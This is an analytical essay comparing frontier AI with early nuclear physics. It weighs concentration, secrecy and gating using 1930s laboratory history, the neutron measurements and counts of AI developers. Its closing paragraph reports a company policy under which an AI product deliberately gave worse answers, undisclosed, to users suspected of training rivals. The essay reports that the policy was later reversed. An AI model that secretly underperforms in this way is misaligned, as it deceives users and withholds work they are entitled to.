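# Frontier AI research compared with early nuclear physics as a closed field

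## What the comparison claims and who makes it

In the 1930s, a handful of laboratories in Europe and the United States did the leading work in nuclear physics and published their results in journals that anyone could buy. In 1940, physicists in the United States and Britain began withholding papers on uranium. By the end of 1942, the US Army was running the American work as the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. People who build, study or regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often compare their field with this episode, usually to warn of a danger or to recommend some form of control.

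The comparison contains three independent claims, about concentration, secrecy and gating. Concentration means that only a few places have the people, equipment or money to do the field's leading work, whether or not they publish it. Secrecy means that groups withhold results, methods or data from outsiders. Gating means that some authority controls who may enter the field or use its products.

A field can be closed in one of these senses and open in another. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is one of very few places that can do its kind of experiment, and it publishes the results. A software company may guard its methods closely even though nobody has the power to stop a rival from starting up. A drug regulator can restrict the sale of a medicine whose chemistry anyone may look up.

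### When nuclear physics closed

The discovery behind the episode was fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus by a neutron, an uncharged particle. A uranium nucleus that splits releases more neutrons, and if enough of these split other nuclei, the process sustains itself in a chain reaction. Neutrons released by fission move too fast to sustain a chain reaction in ordinary uranium, so the early reactors needed a moderator, a material such as carbon or heavy water that slows them down. A bomb needs a concentrated supply of fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction and is scarce because it is hard to produce.

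Nuclear physics acquired the three properties at different times.

| Date | Event | Concentrated | Secret | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | James Chadwick identifies the neutron at Cambridge and publishes | Yes | No | No |
| December 1938 to February 1939 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin; Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explain the result; both pairs publish within weeks | Yes | No | No |
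| 1940 | American physicists agree to keep uranium papers out of their journals | Yes | Yes, by their own choice | Hardly |
| 1942 | The US Army takes over the bomb work | Yes | Yes, by order | Yes |
| 1946 | Congress passes the Atomic Energy Act | Yes | Yes, by law | Yes |

The rows simplify the events. The US government had an advisory committee on uranium from October 1939, and the German army took charge of German uranium research that autumn, so when gating began depends on the country. The order still holds for the United States. The field was concentrated for years before its members agreed to keep secrets, and they kept secrets for about two years before the US Army decided who could work on what.

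Concentration alone, then, did not lead to secrecy. The small number of firms able to train the strongest AI models is a reason to think secrecy is feasible, but it doesn't settle whether secrecy would be wise. The physicists of the 1930s were just as few, and they mostly saw no reason to try it.

### Who uses the comparison, and for what

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a frontier laboratory is an organisation that trains them. Training produces the model weights, a very large set of numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights. Compute is the computing hardware and time used to train or run a model. Algorithmic insight is knowledge of how to train or run a model better, and people can share it in a paper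 or in conversation.

Several heads of frontier laboratories have used the nuclear comparison for their own work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recommends Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his employees and has likened himself to the physicist Leo Szilard. He has also described the most powerful models as nuclear material that someone could turn into weapons. These details come from an article on the analogy that *Foreign Affairs* published in September 2026 and the Azerbaijani news site Minval ran in Russian. Szilard is relevant to closed science because he pressed his colleagues to stop publishing on fission before most of them saw the need, though Amodei may not have had this in mind.

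Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, more often cites nuclear institutions. He refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear sites. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) also credits him with the idea of an AI counterpart to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees power plants. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI version of the IAEA. So did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, when an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

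American officials have used the comparison to call for speed. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) quotes a congressional advisory commission on China that in 2024 recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. Gibbons also quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

Altman, Hassabis and Guterres are asking for inspection or licensing, which is closest to gating and is compatible with a good deal of publication, while the commission wanted a race. But the Manhattan Project was concentrated, secret and gated, so a call to repeat it implies all three, whether or not the speaker has thought about them. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina doubted that many had. They expected that plenty of the people calling for such a project would be aghast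 at its working conditions, with the country's experts taken from their jobs and confined to a remote government laboratory under strict secrecy.

Scholars have been more explicit about what they take from the history. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works in the widest survey of this scholarship, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then checked their reference lists for more. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defined broadly enough to include Cold War rivalry. She excluded those that barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendation for AI, or argued only that existing treaties or law should cover particular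 AI applications.

Because of that filter, the 43 works lean towards writers who had already found the comparison useful, since those who think it worthless have little reason to look to nuclear history for recommendations. Hatz does discuss the critics, including several who wrote in newspapers and magazines, but her finding that the analogy performs useful functions carries less weight because it comes from works selected for using it.

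She sorted the works into four problem areas:

- the early development and governance of transformative technologies
- international security risks and strategy
- international institutions and agreements
- domestic safety regulation

Most of this literature concerns what governments did with nuclear technology once the bomb existed. For the years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test, when the field closed, Hatz cites three studies, which reach different conclusions about secrecy. Katja Grace judged in 2015 that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best, though they probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their work. Toby Ord emphasized Soviet spying more in 2022. Zaidi and Dafoe warned in 2021 that secrecy can itself do harm.

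Across all four areas, Hatz finds that the analogy serves three functions. It supplies concepts, such as the theory of deterrence, for describing strategic competition. It offers lessons about what not to do. It also widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss, because statesmen in the 1940s seriously considered handing the most dangerous nuclear work to an international body, an idea that would sound fanciful without that precedent.

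### The argument for closure and its rival

None of those functions amounts to a case for closing a field. That case appears more often in fragments than in full, and it is easier to judge when somebody writes out the steps:

1. Only a few places could do the leading work in nuclear physics.
2. The people in those places were able to withhold it.
3. Withholding it delayed dangerous use by others.
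4. The delay was worth more than the secrecy cost.
5. Frontier AI resembles nuclear physics in all these respects.

If all five hold, frontier laboratories have a reason to withhold their results, or governments have a reason to make them.

The steps depend on one another. The ability to withhold research depends on concentration, because a few dozen people who know each other can agree to stop publishing, while several thousand strangers probably cannot. The claim about delay is harder to establish than the previous two because it concerns what would have happened if the physicists had kept publishing. Hatz reports that Ord notes this difficulty, since history has no direct counterfactuals, and that Zaidi and Dafoe make a similar point about a sample of one. Judging premise 4 then requires weighing effects, the largest of which are a delay of unknown length and drawbacks that nobody recorded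 at the time.

The list does not include gating. The physicists of 1940 withheld papers with almost no authority over them, and the argument would apply to AI companies that did the same. It supports government control only if one also assumes that scientists or firms cannot maintain the secrecy by themselves.

The same history also supports an argument against secrecy. A government that hides its work cannot reassure anyone about it, so rivals assume the worst and speed up, and the first government speeds up in response. Few people inside the programme know enough to question the plan, and when governments later try to agree on limits, they lack the trust to do so. According to Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe hold a similar view, that secrecy can severely damage deliberation within organisations and undermine the trust on which cooperation depends. Their main evidence is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under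 which the United States offered to place atomic energy under an international authority. They list excessive secrecy among the reasons the plan lost support.

But it is only one item in a list of four, alongside growing Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty and domestic political manoeuvring. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study is also among the 43, conclude instead that the Soviets refused because they saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The Soviets might well have seen it that way even if the Americans had published every paper they had. The Baruch Plan is therefore weak evidence that secrecy in particular did the damage.

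The war years give the argument better support. Martin and Halina describe how the fear of a German bomb drove the Allied scientists. Everyone assumed that German physicists had a head start, because Germany had been the center of modern physics. They were nowhere near a working weapon when the war ended, but nobody on the Allied side had known it. Martin and Halina tell this story to show how unusual the urgency was. It also shows how secrecy can intensify a race, since the Americans were competing against a program whose progress they could not see. Open German publication might have calmed them, but it might also have helped them build the bomb sooner, and a single case cannot settle the question.

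The two arguments do not exclude each other, since secrecy could have delayed rivals by some months and also made them more determined. They differ on whether secrecy did more good than harm, and anyone who relies on the nuclear precedent for AI has to take a view on that.

### Objections to the comparison

Critics have mostly disputed premise 5, that the two fields are alike. Horowitz and Kahn made three objections in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They were arguing against non-proliferation as a model for AI governance, but each objection also has a consequence for secrecy.

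They first argued that AI is more general, with uses across the whole economy, while the most important political application of fission was a weapon. If that is right, withholding AI research does more harm than withholding uranium research did, because more people lose something by it. That counts directly against premise 4.

Horowitz and Kahn's next objection concerned excludability, the extent to which someone can restrict access to a resource. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and AI in their view has no equivalent input, though compute comes closest. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But Horowitz and Kahn argued that smugglers had already moved large numbers of restricted chips into China, that the dominance of these firms was temporary, and that better algorithms reduce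 the need for hardware. They added that technical knowledge can be copied and shared indefinitely.

Nuclear knowledge was as easy to copy as model weights are, but a physicist who learned how a bomb worked still had no plutonium, so a leak was seldom enough to produce a bomb. A thief who copies a trained model's weights has the product, provided he has the hardware to run it. Secrecy therefore matters more for weights than it did for physics papers, and a single failure does more harm. One of the works Hatz reviewed, by Sastry and colleagues, accepts compute as a rough counterpart to uranium but finds no direct nuclear parallel to the release of trained weights.

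Their third objection was that the strategic value of AI is continuous. A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old, crude one changes its position in the world. AI systems vary by degree, and one slightly worse than the best is still useful. Delay therefore achieves less than it did in the 1940s, because a party that is held back can still use last year's model. Horowitz and Kahn allowed that a future superintelligence might bring back the all-or-nothing effect by giving its maker a lasting lead, though they considered the concept ambiguous and unproven.

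The *Foreign Affairs* article covers some of the same ground. In Minval's translation, it contrasts nuclear material, which inspectors can track and count, with the components of AI. It also contrasts weapons that states built and still control with models that private companies develop for profit, faster than governments can regulate them. A Romanian summary, Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, includes the point that people can copy, transfer and adapt models. According to the English original, which Gibbons quotes, nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a capability that anyone can use and improve, as happens when a company launches a product. AI already has gatekeepers in the sense used here, most of them private, since a company's chief executive decides on such a release. Gibbons likens that power to an American president's sole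 authority to launch nuclear weapons, and finds both arrangements worrying.

The article also questions how well nuclear control worked. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs because of the expense, while India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea got the bomb anyway. The article doesn't attribute any country's restraint to ignorance of the physics. This bears on premise 3 because it suggests that expense and coercion were mostly what slowed the bomb's spread after the 1950s. It doesn't show what effect secrecy had in the first few years, when there was more to hide.

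Other critics dispute how concentrated AI research is, or how well its danger is understood. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists objected that AI development is spread across tens of firms and countries. That count covers AI development in general, whereas premise 1 requires only that the leading work be confined to a few places. Experts at a meeting reported on by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) said that nuclear danger is certain and comparatively well understood, while AI risks remain uncertain, changeable and spread across military and civilian life.

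Much of this criticism describes the nuclear world after Hiroshima, with its treaties, arsenals and inspectors. In early 1940, university scientists did most of the work in nuclear physics, governments were slow to take an interest, and physicists disagreed about whether a bomb was possible. On those points, AI is more like nuclear physics in 1940 than the nuclear arsenals of 1960. Only the objections about generality, the ease of copying a finished model and commercial motive still apply to a comparison with 1940, when physicists had no shareholders waiting for a product.

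The same distinction weakens a column Mint published in October 2026. The columnist called the atomic bomb and AI polar opposites because the US government initiated and oversaw the whole bomb project and understood exactly what science it was dealing with. That is a fair description of how the Manhattan Project was managed, but it leaves out the three years in which refugee and university physicists did the research and tried to get officials to pay attention. It also credits those officials with an understanding that nobody had, since no one had yet produced a chain reaction when the army took over.

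That last fact also causes trouble for Martin and Halina. Their essay, which dates from 2019, opens with the claim that the hard scientific work was finished before the Manhattan Project began, so that a crash programme could proceed from well-understood principles. AI, they argued, has no such principles to build on. The chronology supports them only in part:

- They date the neutron to 1930. Chadwick identified it in 1932.
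- They place fission among the things physicists worked out through the 1930s. Hahn and Strassmann found it in December 1938, and Niels Bohr and John Wheeler published the main theory of it in September 1939.
- Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley identified plutonium in early 1941, and kept the discovery out of print until 1946.
- Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942, months after the army had taken charge.
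- In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, found that plutonium from reactors split spontaneously too often for the simple bomb design they had planned, and had to change course.

By 1942, then, physicists had the basic framework but still lacked a fair amount of the physics. They still had major discoveries to withhold, above all plutonium, so the episode is a better test of scientific secrecy than Martin and Halina's account would suggest. If the science had been complete and in print by 1940, withholding papers could have protected only engineering. Their picture of AI is also out of date. They wrote that no AI project came near the Manhattan Project's budget, about $30 billion in the money of their day, which is no longer true. Companies have also built general-purpose models without first settling the principles of intelligence, so the lack of settled principles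 has been less of an obstacle than the essay implied.

Hatz answers the critics that the comparison can be useful even if the two cases are not closely alike. A shared vocabulary helps people say precisely how the cases differ, and people learn something by discovering that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a persuasive defence of studying the history, but it doesn't support the argument for closure, which asserts that the cases are alike. Anyone who says that secrecy gained time in the 1940s and would do so again must assume that AI resembles nuclear physics in whatever made secrecy work. The rival argument also depends on a likeness. Hatz counts the failure of the Baruch Plan as a cautionary lesson, but it is a warning about AI only if governments today would interpret a one-sided offer as Stalin's did.

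## How few places could do the work

The argument for closure starts from the premise that few places can do the leading work, but in nuclear physics the number depends on what one counts. In March 1939 only two laboratories were measuring the neutrons that fission releases. By 1940 the United States and Europe had 27 cyclotrons, the field's most expensive machines, running or under construction. Counts for AI vary even more, from one company that makes almost all the leading chips to millions of public software projects.

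### The laboratories of the 1930s

Eight centres did much of the best-known nuclear research of the decade.

| Centre | Leading figures | Best-known work |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge (Cavendish Laboratory) | Ernest Rutherford, James Chadwick, John Cockcroft, E. T. S. Walton | The neutron and the first splitting of nuclei with an accelerator, both in 1932 |
| Paris | Frédéric Joliot, Irène Curie | Artificial radioactivity, 1934 |
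| Rome | Enrico Fermi | Making elements radioactive with neutrons, 1934 |
| Berlin | Otto Hahn, Fritz Strassmann and, until 1938, Lise Meitner | Fission, 1938 |
| Copenhagen | Niels Bohr | Theory, and a yearly conference |
| Berkeley | Ernest Lawrence | The cyclotron |
| Columbia University, New York | Harold Urey, later Fermi and Leo Szilard | Heavy hydrogen, 1932, and neutrons from fission, 1939 |
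| Carnegie Institution, Washington | Merle Tuve | High-voltage accelerators |

The table isn't complete, since Vienna, Princeton and the California Institute of Technology also had active groups. But the leading people could still fit in one room. In *1932—Moving into the new physics* (1972), the historian Charles Weiner reports that the 22 foreign guests at Bohr's conference of April 1932 came from 17 institutions in nine countries. He also describes how fast the field then grew. In the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, nuclear physics rose from 8% of items in 1932 to 18% in 1933 and 32% by 1937. American universities awarded two doctorates for nuclear research in 1930 and 41 in 1939. Berkeley alone accounted for 38% of the increase in nuclear papers between 1932 and 1933.

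Equipment limited who could join the field. Breaking up nuclei required fast particles, and until 1932 their source was naturally radioactive material, which was scarce. Chadwick found the neutron using polonium he had prepared from used radon tubes that a colleague had brought to Cambridge from Baltimore. Accelerators offered an alternative. Cockcroft and Walton's worked at up to about 600,000 volts, and its successors needed more.

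Lawrence's cyclotron avoided enormous voltages by using a modest one many times. A magnet bent the particles into a spiral path inside two hollow electrodes with a gap between them. Each time the particles crossed the gap, an alternating voltage gave them another push. In January 1932 an eleven-inch version accelerated protons to more than a million electron volts with only 4,000 volts on the electrodes.

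In *Lawrence and His Laboratory*, John Heilbron and Robert Seidel calculated the costs of what was then the largest laboratory for nuclear science in the world. Between 1931 and 1940, it spent more than $162,000 on buildings and machines and at least $390,000 on running them, or roughly $13 million in total in today's money. That excludes about a hundred years of combined free labour from unemployed physicists who wanted to work on cyclotrons.

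In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Kaiser's Interview* (2014), the historian David Kaiser said that the federal government played practically no part in American campus research before the war, and that local industry, private donors and foundations such as Rockefeller and Carnegie paid for it instead. Lawrence's physics laboratory was a partial exception. The state of California met about 40% of its running costs and the federal government another 20%, partly through Depression-era work schemes. Private sources paid the rest and about 80% of the capital costs. Lawrence told Bohr that he had taken up biological work partly because money for medicine was easier to get.

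Most nuclear physics was still cheaper than this. Weiner reports that by 1939 only a third of the nuclear papers in the *Physical Review* acknowledged any funding.

The laboratories with scarce equipment didn't guard it either. Rutherford told the Rockefeller Foundation in 1933 that his staff had given visitors "as much information as we possess" about their methods. He was asking for money to send Cockcroft to see the American machines, and he expected the Americans to be equally frank. Gilbert Lewis, a chemist at Berkeley, sent Rutherford a sample of heavy hydrogen to use in the Cambridge accelerators, which competed with Berkeley's own. Lawrence gave blueprints for the cyclotron to anyone who wanted them. Most physicists didn't know the cyclotron was patented. Neither Lawrence nor the non-profit Research Corporation, which held the patent, enforced it.

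Physicists trained at Berkeley spread the skills that blueprints left out. By June 1938 they were building cyclotrons in Copenhagen, Stockholm, Paris, Cambridge, Liverpool and Tokyo, and at more than a dozen American institutions. Two years later, by Heilbron and Seidel's count, 22 cyclotrons existed or were under construction in the United States and five were running in Europe. Only one laboratory had a cyclotron in 1932, but the machine was fairly common by the end of the decade, largely because its inventor wanted it to spread.

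Equipment was also a poor guide to where the decade's main discovery would be made. Heilbron and Seidel credit Berkeley, alone or jointly, with one in ten of all known nuclear reactions in 1935 and almost one in two by 1939. Yet no cyclotron laboratory had made a major discovery by 1940. Berkeley had enough energy to split nuclei before Cambridge did, but it hadn't built the instruments to detect the result. Researchers in Paris found artificial radioactivity with natural sources, and Hahn and Strassmann found fission in Berlin with apparatus that fit on a desk. Berkeley's money and machines gave it a lead in making isotopes and cataloguing reactions, but not in ideas.

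### Fission in many laboratories, its neutrons in two

News of fission reached New York in January 1939, and checking it was easy. The halves of a split uranium nucleus fly apart with far more energy than any particle uranium emits naturally, so each split produces an unmistakably large pulse in an ionisation chamber, a gas-filled detector that was ordinary equipment in nuclear physics. Many laboratories confirmed fission soon after hearing of it. On 4 February, Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was trying to understand what happened in fission and supposed that every nuclear physics laboratory was doing the same.

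Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many new neutrons each fission released, which was harder to measure. Experimenters had to bombard uranium with neutrons to split its nuclei, so the few new neutrons were hard to distinguish from the many already there. The historian Spencer Weart, who reconstructed the episode from letters and interviews, judges that only a few places would have tried the measurement. His *Scientists with a secret* (1976) lists the requirements as ingenuity, a powerful source of radioactivity and an interest in chain reactions.

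He finds two groups that did it, one in Paris and one at Columbia. In Paris, Joliot worked with Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski. At Columbia, Fermi worked with Herbert Anderson and H. B. Hanstein, while Szilard worked with Walter Zinn. These eight people signed the papers in which the two groups first reported neutrons from fission. Even they had trouble measuring the most important quantity, the number of neutrons released per fission. The Columbia group estimated about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible, and the Paris group estimated between three and four. The true figure is about 2.5.

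A laboratory needed more than good equipment to belong to this group. At the Carnegie Institution, Richard Roberts and his colleagues also saw neutrons coming from uranium that winter. But these neutrons were a by-product of radioactivity in the fragments, appearing over a period of seconds after the fission, and were too few to sustain a chain reaction. A news agency reported the result as though it were the important one, and later described the Paris finding as a confirmation of it. A reader of the press would have counted three laboratories in the group, one more than a physicist who understood the experiments would have.

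Interest in chain reactions was the least obvious of Weart's requirements and perhaps the rarest. Szilard had been looking for a chain reaction since 1933, when hardly anyone else thought it worth the trouble. In early 1939 most physicists had no particular reason to think that neutrons from fission were important. In 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, two Berkeley physicists with the best machines in the world for the purpose, produced the new element neptunium from uranium. This was the essential first step towards plutonium, but they failed to see what it had to do with the fission problem. So there will usually be more laboratories that could have done an experiment than laboratories where someone would have thought of it.

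The people involved did not know how few they were. The French, like Fermi, believed that scientists everywhere were working hard on the question. This mattered because the two groups disagreed over whether to publish, and a group that thinks it has a dozen rivals has little to gain by withholding its results.

The work was confined to two groups in March 1939, but not for long. By February 1940, according to Weart's list, scientists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had all worked out that a self-sustaining reactor was possible if they could find a suitable moderator. They started from the published neutron results, so this doesn't show how long the work would have taken without them.

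The count that matters for secrecy is the number of groups that can take the step someone wants to withhold, at the time they want to withhold it. The neutron experiment was a very favourable case, because two laboratories and eight authors are about as few as a competitive field can have. Fission itself was a hopeless case because too many groups could take that step.

### Losing scientists and losing buildings

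Columbia owed its part in the neutron experiment largely to refugees. Fermi, who had left Italy because its race laws affected his Jewish wife, arrived in New York about three weeks before the news of fission did. Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled the Nazis by way of England, had no job. If people carried the ability to do nuclear physics with them, a government could lose that ability by driving them out, and another country could gain it without building anything.

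In *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016), the economist Fabian Waldinger tested a general version of this idea by comparing science departments at German and Austrian universities that lost staff with those that lost buildings. The comparison is a natural experiment because the two events behind these losses affected departments unevenly, for reasons that had little to do with their research.

A Progress Forum post that shares the study's title, *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, describes how German universities lost staff to Nazi dismissals and buildings to Allied bombing. On 7 April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law that expelled Jews and political opponents from the civil service, and so from the universities. More than 1,000 academics lost their positions, including 15% of physicists, 14% of chemists and almost 19% of mathematicians. Some departments lost nobody, while others lost as many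 as 60% of their professors. Whether bombs hit a particular university building was close to random, because British crews were aiming at whole cities and only about a fifth of them got within five miles of their target.

Waldinger measured output by citations and publications in leading journals, and followed the departments to 1980. He reported the effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much output normally varied.

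| | Loss of scientists | Loss of buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-run effect of a 10% loss | Output fell by 0.2 SD | Output fell by 0.05 SD |
| Long-run effect | Persisted until at least 1980 | Did not persist; bombed departments were doing better by 1970 |
| Estimated papers lost from leading journals | 9,576, or 33.5% (1933–1980) | 1,028, or 5.7% (1944–1980) |

In total, German and Austrian science lost about nine times as many leading papers to the dismissals as to the bombs. The scientists who remained were as productive as before, but their departments declined because they could no longer recruit at the same level. This effect was strongest in departments that had lost a top scientist. Losing someone in the top 5% reduced a department's long-run output by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations.

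These results support the view that laboratories of the period consisted mainly of their people, but the evidence has limits. The dismissed physicists were much better than average. They made up 15% of the profession but had received 64% of the citations to work published before 1933, so losing a tenth of a department this way was worse than losing a random tenth. The departments were also recruiting under a regime that had just expelled their colleagues, which may have deterred good candidates as much as the absence of stars did. Finally, the study measures only what German and Austrian departments lost. The world as a whole lost far less, because much of the talent moved elsewhere, including to Princeton.

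When bombs wrecked an institute of applied physics at Cologne, it claimed a little over $800,000 in damages (in 2011 dollars), less than a single instrument can cost now. Waldinger's estimates of the bombing's effect hardly differ between mathematics and chemistry, even though chemistry needs laboratories. This may be due to small samples, or it may be that most of what the bombs destroyed was ordinary and easy to replace.

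In *The returns to physical capital*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) accept that universities recover from losing generic facilities, which anyone can buy, but point out that research also depends on equipment that markets don't supply. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021), from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, reports that scientists who lost specialised equipment in laboratory fires, floods and explosions produced substantially less research, and that the reduction lasted.

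By this reasoning, the dismissals would be a good guide to the AI industry if its main scarce input were skilled people, and a poor one if it were compute. Frontier laboratories need both. A researcher who changes employer can take algorithmic insight along, as Fermi took his knowledge of neutrons, but cannot take a data centre. Fermi could be useful at Columbia within weeks, whereas someone who leaves a frontier laboratory today can be as useful only at another organisation that has the hardware.

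### Counting AI organisations

The importance of equipment is also reflected in who produces notable models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts 95 such models for 2025. Companies made 87, companies and universities together made five, universities alone made one, and other kinds of organisation made two. American organisations had a part in 50 and Chinese ones in 30, while South Korea came third with five.

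OpenAI made 19 of the models, Google 12, the Chinese company Alibaba 11 and Anthropic seven. At least 16 other organisations made one or more, so the list of developers isn't especially short. The data come from Epoch AI, a research institute whose staff choose the models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or frequent citation. The counts therefore include many models that were never the strongest of their day.

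The strongest models come from fewer places. Epoch AI also maintains a capability index, and every model in its table of record scores since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The table leaves out models that came a close second. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows American and Chinese models trading the lead several times since early 2025. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and in March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7%. The two sources evidently measure capability differently. Together they suggest that three companies set the records, while several others are close enough to know roughly how to build such models.

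Counting other kinds of AI work produces anything from one to several million.

| What is counted | How many |
|---|---|
| Makers of leading AI chips | TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of them |
| Companies with a record score since GPT-4, in Epoch AI's table | 3 |
| Organisations with a notable model in 2025 | At least 20 |
| Open-source AI projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code | 5.6 million |

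The same pattern held in 1939, when many laboratories could see fission but only two could count its neutrons. Attention and ingenuity did much to determine which physicists could do the harder work, while compute plays a larger part in AI. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and now equals that of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Stanford HAI. Nvidia's products account for more than 60% of the total, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Google and Amazon also rent computing capacity to others, so a newcomer may have to buy its main input from a competitor.

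There was no such bottleneck in 1930s physics. Uranium was available, the neutron sources were small, and Lawrence was giving his machine away.

Results do not depend on compute alone, though. Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, does about as well on several tests as Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Its makers achieved this mainly by pruning and selecting their training data. This is a modest counterpart to Hahn and Strassmann's work, because it shows that a group with less money can match a richer one on particular tasks some time later, whereas they discovered fission first, with a desktop apparatus. Universities likewise produced many of the ideas behind current AI models, but the models that break records now come from companies.

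AI researchers are more widely spread than record-breaking models. China leads the world in AI publications and in citations to them, and accounted for 41 of the 100 most cited papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, though Switzerland and Singapore have the most per capita. But the number moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. In the 1930s, by contrast, arriving refugees strengthened American physics until it led the world. If Waldinger is right that good researchers attract other good researchers, the fall in arrivals ought eventually to weaken America's position, though it would take years to show in the quality of models.

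### Few places and many people

In 2023, after seeing the film *Oppenheimer*, machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert compared the size of the two fields in *AI researchers' challenges*, an essay for his newsletter, Interconnects. He wrote that nuclear physics was accessible to "a relative few", while AI is developing at an extremely broad scale, helped by researchers who post papers online before peer review.

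It is true that relatively few people could do nuclear physics and that AI is practised on a broad scale, but these claims describe different tasks. The first refers to people who could do experiments, while the second includes students, hobbyists and programmers who adapt models that others have trained. In both fields, few people could take the next major step. More could follow the literature, though the number would be several orders of magnitude larger for AI.

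Lambert's contrast is more convincing if it is about the number of people inside each leading organisation. The Paris group had three members. Lawrence's laboratory was exceptionally large, with 40 people in its 1937–1938 staff photograph. Each of the leading AI companies employs thousands. Only some of them know how the best model works, but there must be far more than eight. Executives at three companies could agree on a policy as easily as physicists at two laboratories could, and perhaps more easily, because they have authority over their staff. But keeping to it would require discretion from many more people, who change jobs and know colleagues at rival firms.

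Publication has dispersed in the same way. Weart notes that in 1939 nearly every important American physics paper passed through the office of John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*. Anyone who wanted to know who was working on fission neutrons could have asked him. Nobody holds that position in AI. Some contributors are still large, and Lambert guessed that removing Google DeepMind's papers from the main conferences would be like removing those of MIT and Stanford. But when one company stops publishing, everyone else can continue.

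### Military money and private money

Governments eventually replaced the foundations and donors that had funded physics before the war. In a lecture at MIT, Kaiser (2020) cited the historian Paul Forman's figures for American physics. Funding for basic research, which aims at knowledge rather than a particular device, grew 25-fold in the fifteen years from the eve of the Second World War. In 1949, 96% of the money for such research at universities came from defence-related agencies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, a nominally civilian body responsible for nuclear weapons. Congress set up the National Science Foundation in 1950 as a civilian alternative, but by 1954 the defence-related share had risen to 98%.

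Those percentages cover open-ended academic research and exclude weapons design. They show how completely a field can come to depend on one funder, even when its members study whatever interests them. A physicist who disliked the military's terms had almost nowhere else to apply.

Private companies and their investors pay for frontier AI. Andy Konwinski, a founder of the software company Databricks, puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars. That is more than a hundred times what Lawrence's laboratory spent in a decade, after adjusting for inflation. Because the money is private, governments have much less leverage over frontier AI than they had over postwar physics. The US government could influence physicists by deciding what to fund, but to influence an AI company that does not need its money, it has to pass a law, offer a contract or ask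 for voluntary cooperation.

Military and private funding have also had different effects on concentration. Military funding made American physics dependent on one funder, but it spread the work among more places. Universities across the country acquired accelerators and large graduate programmes, and the number of departments awarding physics doctorates doubled in the boom that followed the launch of Sputnik in 1957. AI has several funders, but each spends mainly on its own laboratory, which has left universities with little of the equipment they would need for frontier research. Private funding therefore does not guarantee a dispersed field, and public funding can make a field less concentrated even when it comes with conditions.

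### Danger or convenience

Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) that a handful of companies are coming to decide who may work at the frontier and which lines of research they may pursue. He compares AI with railways, electricity and the internet, which changed who held power as well as what people could make. He says the internet stayed open because particular people chose to keep its basic protocols free for anyone to build on, even though telecommunications and computing firms had good reason to close it.

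Konwinski's main example is a policy Anthropic adopted that let its product give worse answers, without disclosure, to users who seemed to be training a competing system with it. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski is less troubled by the decision than by the company's assumption that it was entitled to make it. The episode supports him on that point, since no outside body had to approve the policy. It also shows that public criticism could still lead a company to reverse a policy, although critics can only object to policies they have heard about.

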